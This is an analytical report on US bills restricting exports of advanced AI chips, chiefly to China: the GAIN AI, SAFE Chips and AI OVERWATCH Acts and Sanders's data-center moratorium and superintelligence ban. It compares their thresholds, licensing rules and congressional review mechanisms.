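The Senate passed its defense bill 77–20 on October 9, 2025, with GAIN in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote was on the whole bill, so the margin is poor evidence of how many senators supported GAIN. The amendment was controversial at the White House, where David Sacks had been urging Republican senators since September to drop it, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

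Nvidia called the bill "another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule." The comparison had some basis, since the September amendment required licenses for chip exports to every country outside three groups of mostly friendly countries. But the amendment did not include the Diffusion Rule's caps on computing power, and its right of first refusal applied only to sales to embargoed countries and to countries hosting an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. The November bill dropped the wider license requirement.

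The House had passed a defense bill without GAIN, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. On December 3, Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican senators, according to Brown's (2025) *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Huang told reporters that GAIN was "even more detrimental" to the country than the Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. The negotiators left GAIN out that week. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described their decision as a major win for Nvidia. They released the final text on December 8, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, and the president signed the bill ten days later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

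### The SAFE Chips Act

The day after Huang's visit, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* with Republicans Tom Cotton and David McCormick and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim. Banks and Warren later joined them, as did Republican Dan Sullivan and Democrat Tim Kaine, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

The bill orders the Commerce Department to deny every license to export an advanced data-center chip to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company headquartered in one of them, wherever the chip would go. Its processing thresholds match GAIN's, but its memory bandwidth threshold is 4,100 gigabytes per second instead of 1,400. The H20's bandwidth is about 4,000, so Commerce could keep licensing that chip, but not the H200, which is far over the processing limit.

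The sponsors presented the SAFE Chips Act as support for the president. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, describes the bill as putting the administration's "current limits" into law. A month earlier, Trump had told CBS that he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*. But four days after the senators introduced the bill, Trump announced the H200 sales, so the bill would now have reversed his policy.

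The bill's duty to deny licenses has no end date, although news reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025), described a halt of at least 30 months. After 30 months, Commerce could change the thresholds, but the ban would continue at the old ones until it did. The End-User Review Committee, the interagency panel that decides which companies go on the Entity List, would have to approve any change by majority vote.

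Commerce would also have to brief two congressional committees at least 30 days before publishing a change. It would have to explain how the resulting sales would affect China's leading AI companies and its military and cyber capabilities, and how the United States would keep its lead in computing power. The committees could object, but Congress would need to pass another law to stop the change.

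If Congress had enacted the bill in December 2025, the thresholds would have stayed fixed until June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term. The bill also fixes the TPP formula as it stood before enactment, so BIS could not free a chip from the controls by changing the formula. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and the bill was still under deliberation in mid-2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act* (2025).

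### A priority rule compared with a freeze

The two bills would treat the same order from China differently, depending on the chip and on whether American customers had unfilled orders for comparable chips.

| Chinese order | GAIN AI Act | SAFE Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| H20s, no American backlog | BIS may approve | BIS may approve |
| H20s, American backlog | BIS must deny | BIS may approve |
| H200s, no American backlog | BIS may approve | BIS must deny |
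| H200s, American backlog | BIS must deny | BIS must deny |

GAIN restricts sales to China most when chips are scarce. If Nvidia caught up with its American orders, the bill would no longer stop it from selling its strongest chips to China, though BIS could still refuse a license. The September amendment had included a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that Commerce should deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but the November bill left it out. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, had a point when he called the measure protectionism in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, because the bill makes a sale depend on American demand rather than on whether the chip could help China's military.

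SAFE would keep computing power from China more directly than GAIN, and it would be easier to enforce. An official can compare a chip's specifications with SAFE's thresholds, whereas GAIN requires someone to judge Nvidia's order book and production forecasts, which Nvidia knows far better than BIS does. But fixed thresholds become outdated. If Huawei could mass-produce chips as good as the H200, banning H200 exports would achieve much less, and Commerce would still have to enforce the ban until the 30 months ended.

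### What survived

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, says "core principles" of the January 2026 H200 rule came from GAIN. The rule's certification on American supply resembles GAIN's. But BIS did not adopt GAIN's public notice or right of first refusal, so American buyers have no procedure for claiming chips before they go to China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks got into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026, would write a similar certification into law but make Commerce, not the seller, responsible for it. It also adopts GAIN's exemption for trusted American companies, including the 10% ownership limit, according to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracking site. The Senate version would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months, a shorter version of the SAFE Chips Act's fixed limits.

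## The AI OVERWATCH Act: review by Congress and a ban on the strongest chips

Trump signed the defense bill without GAIN on December 18, 2025. The same day, Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chair, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before it licensed a sale of AI chips to China, much as the State Department does before a large arms sale. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, on January 21, 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect.

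The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have let Commerce license even a Blackwell for China after Congress had 30 days to object. The committee added a ban on the strongest chips. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version with the same ban on April 30, joined by two more senators from each party, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

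### Which chips the bill covers, and which it bans

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-center chips into two tiers. BIS may license a "covered" chip for China after notifying Congress, but must refuse every license for a "restricted" one. A chip is covered if BIS already controls it as an advanced AI chip, or if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
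- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

A covered chip is also restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. A separate clause restricts any chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026" that meets one of the three processing tests for covered chips.

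Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its silicon die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is under 3.2. The H20 therefore falls below the thresholds of all three processing tests. But its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second is nearly three times the limit, so it is a covered chip. Khawam wrote only that the memory test "may" capture the H20, which is more cautious than necessary.

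The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, well above 4,800 and well below 21,000. Its die is the same size as the H20's, which gives it a density of about 19.4, just under 21. It is covered but not restricted, and BIS could still license it.

For the Blackwell B200, the Institute for Progress's comparison of memory use gives a way to work out the TPP. By its figures, 75,000 B200s have 1.7 times the processing power of 100,000 H200s:

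1.7 × 100,000 × 15,832 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 35,900

The B200 is far above the bill's limit of 21,000, so it is restricted and BIS would have to refuse to license its export. The limit matches the ceiling in BIS's January rule, so for chips already on sale the bill would mostly put the administration's existing limit into law.

The clause on newer chips goes further than the January rule. If Nvidia launched a chip with a TPP of 5,000 in 2027, BIS could not license it for China, although it could still license the H200, which is three times as powerful. Khawam explains that the drafters wanted to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The clause would also shrink the market over time, because once Nvidia stopped making H200s, it would have few powerful chips left that BIS could license.

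But the clause sets no limit on memory. Nvidia could release a successor to the H20 with a TPP just under 2,400, a density under 3.2 and any amount of memory bandwidth, and BIS could license it after notifying Congress. Like the H20, such a chip would be poor for training but good for inference. The bill also doesn't define "first marketed", so Nvidia and BIS could disagree about whether an H200 with different memory is a new chip.

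Both tiers exclude chips that the seller neither designs nor markets for data centers. The bill therefore does not cover the weaker graphics card that Chinese companies ordered by the million in 2026 if Nvidia sells it for gaming or workstations, regardless of how buyers use it.

As in GAIN, the license requirement depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and lets the Secretary of State add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. It also forbids general licenses, which would let exporters ship to many buyers without applying for each sale.

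### One application, step by step

Alibaba is one of the companies that BIS has cleared to buy 75,000 H200s. Suppose the Senate bill became law and Nvidia applied again for the same sale.

BIS, Defense, State and Energy would first review the application as they do now. Before approving it, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license, including the number of chips, the end user and all the conditions. BIS would then have to wait at least 30 days before issuing the license, or 60 days if it sent the documents between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually away.

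With the application, the head of BIS would have to certify four things:

- The license has verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that Alibaba has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers.
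- The sale will not harm American technology leadership or the US advantage over China in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm US national security.

BIS would also have to submit the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale would affect the American share of the world market for AI models, cloud services and chips. The Director of National Intelligence could attach a dissenting assessment.

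The military certification would be the hardest to give honestly. It requires BIS to state that the US government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports these capabilities. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so the government plainly has such information about it. BIS must also explain how the license conditions deal with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services, though no American license can override those laws. If officials took this certification literally, they could approve licenses for very few large Chinese buyers.

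The certification on computing power depends on the meaning of "advantage." If the American lead is compared with what it would have been without the sale, BIS could almost never certify, because another 75,000 H200s in China would shrink the lead unless they displaced Huawei chips. An official who wanted to approve the sale could instead argue that the lead is still growing over time, as CNAS expects it to if American computing power keeps tripling each year. The bill leaves both readings open, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so the dispute would probably stay between BIS and the committees.

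These conditions have loosened since December. The original House bill required BIS to certify that there was enough of every major component, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. BIS could hardly have certified that with SK Hynix sold out for 2026. The Senate bill requires only that the sale not reduce what American buyers can get.

Senator Jim Banks got a third version of the certification requirement into the Senate's defense bill in July. According to his office, Commerce would have to certify that exports will not undermine US supply, divert chip factories' capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access. The reference to existing controls matters a lot because BIS's January rule does not exclude companies merely for being on the Pentagon's list. BIS might therefore be able to certify a sale to Alibaba under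 the July text that it could not honestly certify under the April one.

### Whether Congress can block the sale

The House versions of the bill include a power for Congress to stop a sale by joint resolution, which accounts of the bill usually describe. The Senate bill of April does not include this power. It gives the committees 30 days to read the documents but no special procedure for acting on them.

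| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | BIS may license after notice | Banned | Banned |
| Joint resolution to block a sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fast-track vote on it | Yes | No | No |
| Earliest change to the thresholds | 18 months after a national strategy | 24 months after | 24 months after |

A joint resolution has the same legal force as a bill, and the president can veto it in the same way. Congress can pass one against a particular chip sale at any time, even if no earlier statute provides for it. A clause of this kind is useful because of the procedure attached to it.

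The December bill's procedure was modeled on the law on arms sales. In the Senate, supporters of a resolution could have forced a vote with a simple majority, without needing 60 votes to end debate. In the House, once a committee had reported the resolution, a motion to take it up would have been "highly privileged", which makes it harder for the leadership to keep a resolution off the floor.

Mast dropped both provisions from the version he offered to the House defense bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). He kept the resolution but limited the licensing details it may contain to the type and number of chips and the end user's name, presumably to protect the seller's other commercial information. Without the fast track, the resolution adds almost nothing to Congress's existing powers, and in that respect the June House text is closer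 to the April Senate text than it appears.

Even with the fast track, both chambers would have to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks of receiving the documents to leave time to override a veto. BIS could issue the license once the 30 days were over, and the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure.

### Canceled licenses and a freeze of uncertain length

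If it became law, the Senate bill would immediately cancel every existing license to sell covered chips to a buyer from a country of concern. Nvidia and AMD would have to reapply for any approved chips they had not yet shipped. The cancellation might also affect the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because the bill counts Hong Kong as part of China and requires a license for transfers within a country. A warehouse owner there could need a new license to hand the chips to a new user.

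BIS would at first have to deny each new application within one business day. This requirement would last until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for the whole government to stay ahead of China in AI.

The bill sets no deadline for this strategy. An administration that wanted to resume sales could have one ready when the bill passed and end the freeze in two weeks. If the Commerce Secretary never submitted one, the freeze would never end. The length of the freeze therefore depends mainly on the officials whose licensing decisions the sponsors distrust, and it would probably be short under this administration.

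The strategy could still be useful because the Commerce Secretary would have to take a position on whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, which is the question that divides the two sides of the H200 argument. The strategy must also include an estimate, where feasible, of what Chinese AI companies could do using only Chinese chips made on Chinese machines. The December bill assigned the question about China's own chipmaking to the Director of National Intelligence, but the April bill gives it to the Commerce Secretary, in coordination with the director. This arrangement is less independent because the secretary's own department issues the licenses.

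### Faster exports for trusted American companies

The bill also loosens some controls. Like GAIN, it would let a "trusted United States person" send AI chips to its own data centers abroad without the usual licenses, as long as the chips stay under its ownership and control. Khawam names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as the kind of company that would qualify. The exemption would apply to Blackwells and other restricted chips, because the bill defines restricted chips as a subset of covered chips.

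The ownership limit and the requirement to keep most computing power in the United States come from GAIN. The Senate bill adds that a trusted company must check who its customers are and favor suppliers whose factories help revive American chipmaking. BIS would have 90 days to ask for public comment and write the detailed standards, and would have to consider extending the program to companies in allied countries.

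The December text would have allowed exempt shipments to all but six named countries, one of which was Venezuela. Shipments could therefore have gone to some countries under a US arms embargo, such as Belarus. The April text excludes Hong Kong, Macau and every country in the embargoed group.

Supporters present the exemption as half of the bill's purpose. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes it as a fast track for exports to allies and partners. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite controls warns that the chip bills could drive customers away from American suppliers, as those controls did. The exemption partly answers this concern because it would speed up some sales to friendly countries, whereas the satellite controls slowed them.

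The exemption is only a partial answer because it makes it easier for a French company to rent computing power from Microsoft's data center in France, but does not help that company buy Nvidia's chips and run them itself. Governments that want their own data centers, and do not want to depend on an American cloud company, would still have a reason to look at other suppliers.

A Chinese company could also use the chips in an exempt data center by renting them, without owning them. How well the exemption serves national security therefore depends on the customer checks that BIS would write later and on the remote-access clauses that the White House has since added.

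### The arms-sales law behind the bill

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 has a similar structure. Before approving a major weapons sale, the administration must give Congress 30 days' notice, or 15 for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can stop the sale by joint resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale.

The main reason is the veto, because a president who has just approved a sale will usually veto a resolution against it. With every member present, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. If all of them voted to override, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Five Republican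 senators in the outgoing Congress sponsored or cosponsored this bill or the SAFE Chips Act.

The committee's 42–2 vote shows broad opposition in both parties to selling China advanced chips. It is weaker evidence of how Republicans would vote on a single sale that a Republican president had approved and then defended with a veto, because voting for a general rule is less politically risky for a member.

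Most of the bargaining over arms sales happens before the 30 days begin. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead, and staff ask for briefings on the buyer and the reasons for the sale. If the chair or the senior minority member of a committee places a "hold," the department generally waits until it has dealt with the objection. No statute requires this, but the executive goes along to avoid a public fight with Congress and because ignoring Congress might provoke a stricter law.

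The arrangement has failed before. In 2019 the first Trump administration used the law's emergency waiver to bypass congressional review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and members of both parties threatened to abolish the waiver. In February 2025 the second Trump administration notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's hold.

The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal notice but leaves the informal practice to develop on its own. Khawam doubts that the practice will develop, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. He also does not want Congress to make holds binding, because their value comes from being voluntary and confidential, and because a law that let one committee member stop an export might be unconstitutional.

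The chip bill has no emergency waiver, which makes it stricter in this respect than the arms law it is modeled on. Khawam finds this defensible because the arms law covers allies at war, while no plausible emergency would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### Does the bill take power from the president?

David Sacks shared a social media post that called the bill an assault on Trump's authority over chip exports, adding the comment "Correct." The activist Laura Loomer made the same complaint in January 2026, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), and added that if Democrats won the House, Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China.

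Loomer was wrong that a Democratic speaker could approve sales. Under every version of the bill, only BIS can grant a license, and a joint resolution can only forbid a sale. Loomer did foresee the Democratic victory, but Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, said in November that he strongly supports the chip restrictions in the Senate's defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

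Sacks, on the other hand, was right that the bill limits the president's authority. Congress fairly clearly has the power to do that, because the president controls chip exports only under authority that Congress delegated, and Congress can take some of it back. Congress has also banned certain exports before. The arms law forbids weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism, although the president can waive that ban for essential national security reasons.

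The joint resolution is also constitutional. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president. A joint resolution meets that requirement because it goes to the president, but it rarely works because the president can veto it. No court has struck down the version used for arms sales.

The remaining policy disagreement is over how much discretion a president should have. One argument for discretion is that the president can trade access to chips for concessions in negotiations with Beijing. A statutory ban removes that option, but it also spares the president from Chinese pressure to use it. American officials used to insist that national security controls were not negotiable. Mast openly disagreed with the White House on the underlying policy. "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if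 you want," he told Sacks, adding that he advised the opposite, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Khawam has a better objection to the outright ban. Congress rarely repeals a restriction, even when the technology has changed, so the ban could outlast the reasons for it. He would make Blackwells subject to notice and review too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, so that an administration could quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. But he concedes that this works only if the executive treats oversight as legitimate. If it does not, notice and review would let the administration license Blackwells whenever it could count on 34 senators to sustain a veto. For members who mainly fear a Blackwell sale under this president, the ban is the part of the bill that would reliably prevent one.

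### What review would add

A president determined to sell covered chips such as the H200 could almost certainly do so. The notice requirement could still change which sales the administration proposes, mostly by affecting what Congress knows and when.

BIS had approved chips for China by early May 2026, but the public did not get the full list of buyers until Mast published the licensing records in November, at least six months after the first approvals. Under the bill, the committees would have had each buyer's name, the number of chips and the government's reasoning 30 days before BIS issued the license. They could have asked in a hearing why BIS thought a company on the Pentagon's list would not help the Chinese military, and BIS could still have changed the conditions or refused the license.

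Khawam also expects notification to bring these decisions into public view, as it does with arms sales, but that is less certain for chips. The bill sends the documents to two committees without requiring anyone to publish them, and licensing information is normally confidential under ECRA. Mast had to invoke a special power to release the November records. A chair who agreed with the administration could withhold the documents, though this is unlikely for the next two years because Democrats will chair both committees from January.

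At present the exporter certifies that a Chinese buyer is suitable, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding that it is. The bill would require a senior official to sign a certification, supply the analysis and answer for it if the chips turned up in a military laboratory. This personal responsibility might deter a careful official more than the remote chance of a joint resolution. But the bill contains no penalty for a certification that proves false, so it would do little to deter an official willing to certify sales without good grounds.

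The extra 30 days for review by Congress would matter little in themselves, because BIS's licensing process can already take 90 days or more and Chinese companies have been trying to buy the chips for a year. But uncertainty about the license could ruin some sales. A Chinese buyer that must commit billions of dollars to a data center could prefer Huawei to a supplier whose license Congress is publicly debating.

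### How long the ban would last

News reports have given several lengths for the ban on restricted chips, partly because the April Senate bill contains two provisions that are easy to confuse. The first orders BIS to deny every license for a restricted chip, with no end date. The second fixes the thresholds that define a restricted chip until 24 months after Commerce submits the national strategy. BIS could then change the thresholds, but only after a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

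One could fairly call that a permanent ban with adjustable limits, but the press generally called it a two-year ban. In July, when Banks got the bill into the Senate's defense bill, a news report reposted by his office, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), said the ban on Blackwell-class chips had been shortened from two years to 18 months. Banks's own announcement said the provision affirmed Trump's policy against exporting the most advanced chips and extended it "for 18 months," which sounds like a fixed term.

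In early December congressional leaders cleared the bill for the final defense package with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the talks. The ban would last "at least 18 months," according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The leaders had not released the package as of December 4, so 18 months is the best available figure, and it could be either a fixed term or a minimum.

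If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the 18 months ran from that day, they would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Even then, BIS's own rules would keep Blackwells out of China unless BIS changed them, as it did for the H200. By mid-2028 the Blackwell will be an old chip, since Nvidia is already selling its successor, Vera Rubin. The H200 was also a generation behind when Trump approved it for China, and the administration could make the same case for the Blackwell. A 24-month term from the same date would have left the administration about one month to do so.

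## The Sanders bills: halting chip exports on safety grounds

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to limit chip exports because he thinks advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, whereas the sponsors of the GAIN, SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH bills worry that China could use the chips to catch up with the United States. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, which would stop the construction of AI data centers in the United States and ban exports of AI hardware to any country without similar safeguards. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. Export controls are a much smaller part of that bill.

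### The moratorium on data centers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with warnings from people in the industry and from scientists such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Other warnings are about lost jobs, surveillance and electricity use.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data center, or upgrade an existing one. A site counts as an AI data center if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 20 megawatts would run about 16,000 of these chips, before allowing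 for cooling. This second test applies whatever the computers are used for, so a liquid-cooled weather-forecasting supercomputer that can draw more than 20 megawatts would count.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public
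- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can reject a data center
- data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs

### Which hardware and which destinations

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the same list. The ban would apply to hardware for AI data centers and for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere.

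The hardware includes all semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, such as a network switch or a storage system. There is no minimum TPP, so the ban would cover even the weaker graphics cards that can fall outside the AI OVERWATCH Act, if buyers wanted them for AI at scale.

The ban also covers reexports and transfers within a country, as ECRA defines them. A Malaysian company that already owned Nvidia servers could not sell them to another company in Malaysia for AI use unless Malaysia had comparable laws. The bill does not provide for licenses or waivers.

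The ban depends on where the chips are sent, regardless of who owns the buyer. Microsoft could not send chips to its own data center in Ireland unless Ireland passed the test. The ban would not cover shipments to a Chinese company's data center in a country that did pass, but they would still need a license under BIS's existing rules, which the bill leaves in place.

Read literally, the clause could also disrupt manufacturing. It could cover memory chips that an American plant sends to Taiwan for assembly into AI processors, because their end use would be in an AI data center and Taiwan probably fails the test. The data center would not have to be in Taiwan. The Commerce Department might read the clause more narrowly, but the drafters could have avoided the problem with an exception for assembly.

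The export ban would make the moratorium more effective, because otherwise Nvidia could sell abroad the chips that Americans were no longer allowed to install. Together they would close most of the world market for new AI chips. The export ban has no end date. If Congress passed its own safeguards and ended the moratorium, each foreign country would still have to pass comparable laws before it could buy the chips.

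### What the test would mean for China and for allies

China would almost certainly fail to meet the listed requirements at first, and PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* describes the ban as applying to China. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. This resembles the first requirement on the list, although officials use the assessment largely to control political content. But China subsidizes data centers and does not allow independent unions.

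Still, the bill does not name China, and Beijing could in principle qualify by changing its laws. The required statutes or regulations must be "in effect", but the bill does not require that they be enforced, so a government could pass them, ignore them and ask for the chips. The Secretary of Commerce would have to decide whether such laws were comparable, and the bill gives no guidance on what counts as comparable.

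Most American allies would probably fail as well. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its AI Act does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The EU also puts public money into AI supercomputers, which conflicts with the condition on subsidies. The United States would also fail the test, because Congress has not passed the laws on the list.

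The bill, which Sen. Bernie Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, can also be read more leniently. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says a buyer country needs safeguards to guarantee that AI is safe and effective, that workers are protected and that AI does not harm the environment. If the Commerce Department judged foreign laws by these broad aims, the EU might pass. A secretary who wanted to keep selling could use this reading to approve every friendly country, although a literal reading of each condition could rule them all out.

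### What the superintelligence bill would do about chips

Sanders and Casar announced their second bill on September 3 and released it on September 23. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it US policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The summary does not list chips or countries for these controls. A statement of policy would not stop any particular sale, and the executive branch can already restrict chips under ECRA, so this part of the bill is much weaker than the export ban in S. 4214.

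The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require it to work with the State Department toward international agreements that ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

It also sets a limit on computing power. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on advanced AI systems could resume only once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that the bill's section-by-section summary defines these systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Unlike TPP, this limit counts all the arithmetic in a training run, so a company can reach it with slower chips by using more of them or running them longer.

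Assuming that a training run achieves 40% of the H200's 16-bit speed, the limit works out to:

10^25 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 seconds on one chip, or about 290,000 days

Alibaba, which has US approval to buy 75,000 H200s, could do that much training in about four days if it received them all. A pause under American law would not bind Alibaba in China, so the sponsors need either an agreement with the Chinese government or export limits that prevent Alibaba from getting that many chips.

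### Would countries change their laws to get chips?

Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their competitors did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Companies and countries don't want to stop first because they fear the rest will overtake them.

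Sanders's office says the export ban would "stop a global race." Congress cannot order India or the United Arab Emirates to review AI models, but it can withhold chips until they do. A country that passed the required laws could buy chips again, so governments could join one at a time without waiting for a treaty. Each one that joined would make it a little safer for the next to slow down. The ban gives countries a reason to pass these laws only because doing so would lift it. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, better AI safety laws in China would not make it easier for China to buy Blackwell chips.

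Opponents recognize the same mechanism but object to its results. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* calls government approval of AI products a form of censorship, and predicts that the US government will use hardware controls to press allies and competitors into requiring such approval too.

The pressure would be strongest on countries that want large data centers but make no advanced chips. It would be weakest on China, which has held back H200s that its companies were allowed to buy, and so is unlikely to permit independent unions in order to get more chips.

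The list of conditions also weakens the incentive to adopt AI safety rules. A country with strict safety inspections could still be refused chips because it had subsidized a data center. Since a country must meet every condition, a government that cannot accept the labor or subsidy rules has no reason to adopt the safety rules either. More countries would probably adopt safety rules if the test were limited to safety review.

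Even if China changed nothing, the ban would slow its AI companies by cutting off American chips. It would not affect the chips China makes itself, but for now China makes few. At the average of the 2026 forecasts that CNAS used, Chinese factories would need more than two years to produce as much computing power as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The objection gets stronger the longer the moratorium lasts, because Chinese production would keep growing while American data center capacity did not. Congress would have to legislate on jobs, energy, unions and AI safety before the moratorium could end, which could easily take many years.

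The history of satellite controls is also more relevant to this ban than to a ban on China alone, because S. 4214 would cover friendly countries too. If the ban lasted, allied countries would have a strong reason to build chips and chipmaking machines without American technology, and the United States would lose the sales and its influence over their laws.

Some people who worry about AI also object to the United States acting alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on superintelligence (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Casar told reporters that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies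 on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for domestic regulation, but it does not address what China would do during an American pause.

### Slowing everyone down, or staying ahead

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Many sponsors of the other chip bills disagree with him about selling to China but share his aim of staying ahead. The AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up chip shipments that S. 4214 would stop, those to American companies' data centers abroad.

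| Shipment or project | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|
| H200s for Alibaba in China | BIS may license after notifying Congress | Banned unless China has comparable laws |
| Blackwells for Microsoft's data center in France | No license needed if Microsoft qualifies as trusted | Banned unless France has comparable laws |
| A new AI data center in Texas | No limit | Banned until Congress ends the moratorium |

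The two camps would disagree most if China adopted strict AI safety laws and enforced them. S. 4214 would then no longer block a sale, but a senator who wants the United States to win would still object, because the chips would strengthen China's companies and perhaps its military. The camps would also disagree if the American lead doubled, since Sanders would think the danger was approaching faster.

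S. 4214 cites Amodei as someone willing to slow down if others did, and Amodei has also campaigned to keep advanced chips from China. He met Senator Warren in February 2026, on the day she announced plans for a chip bill with Senator Banks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). It is possible to hold both views, because a larger lead over China could give American companies room to slow down without falling behind, provided they used it for that.

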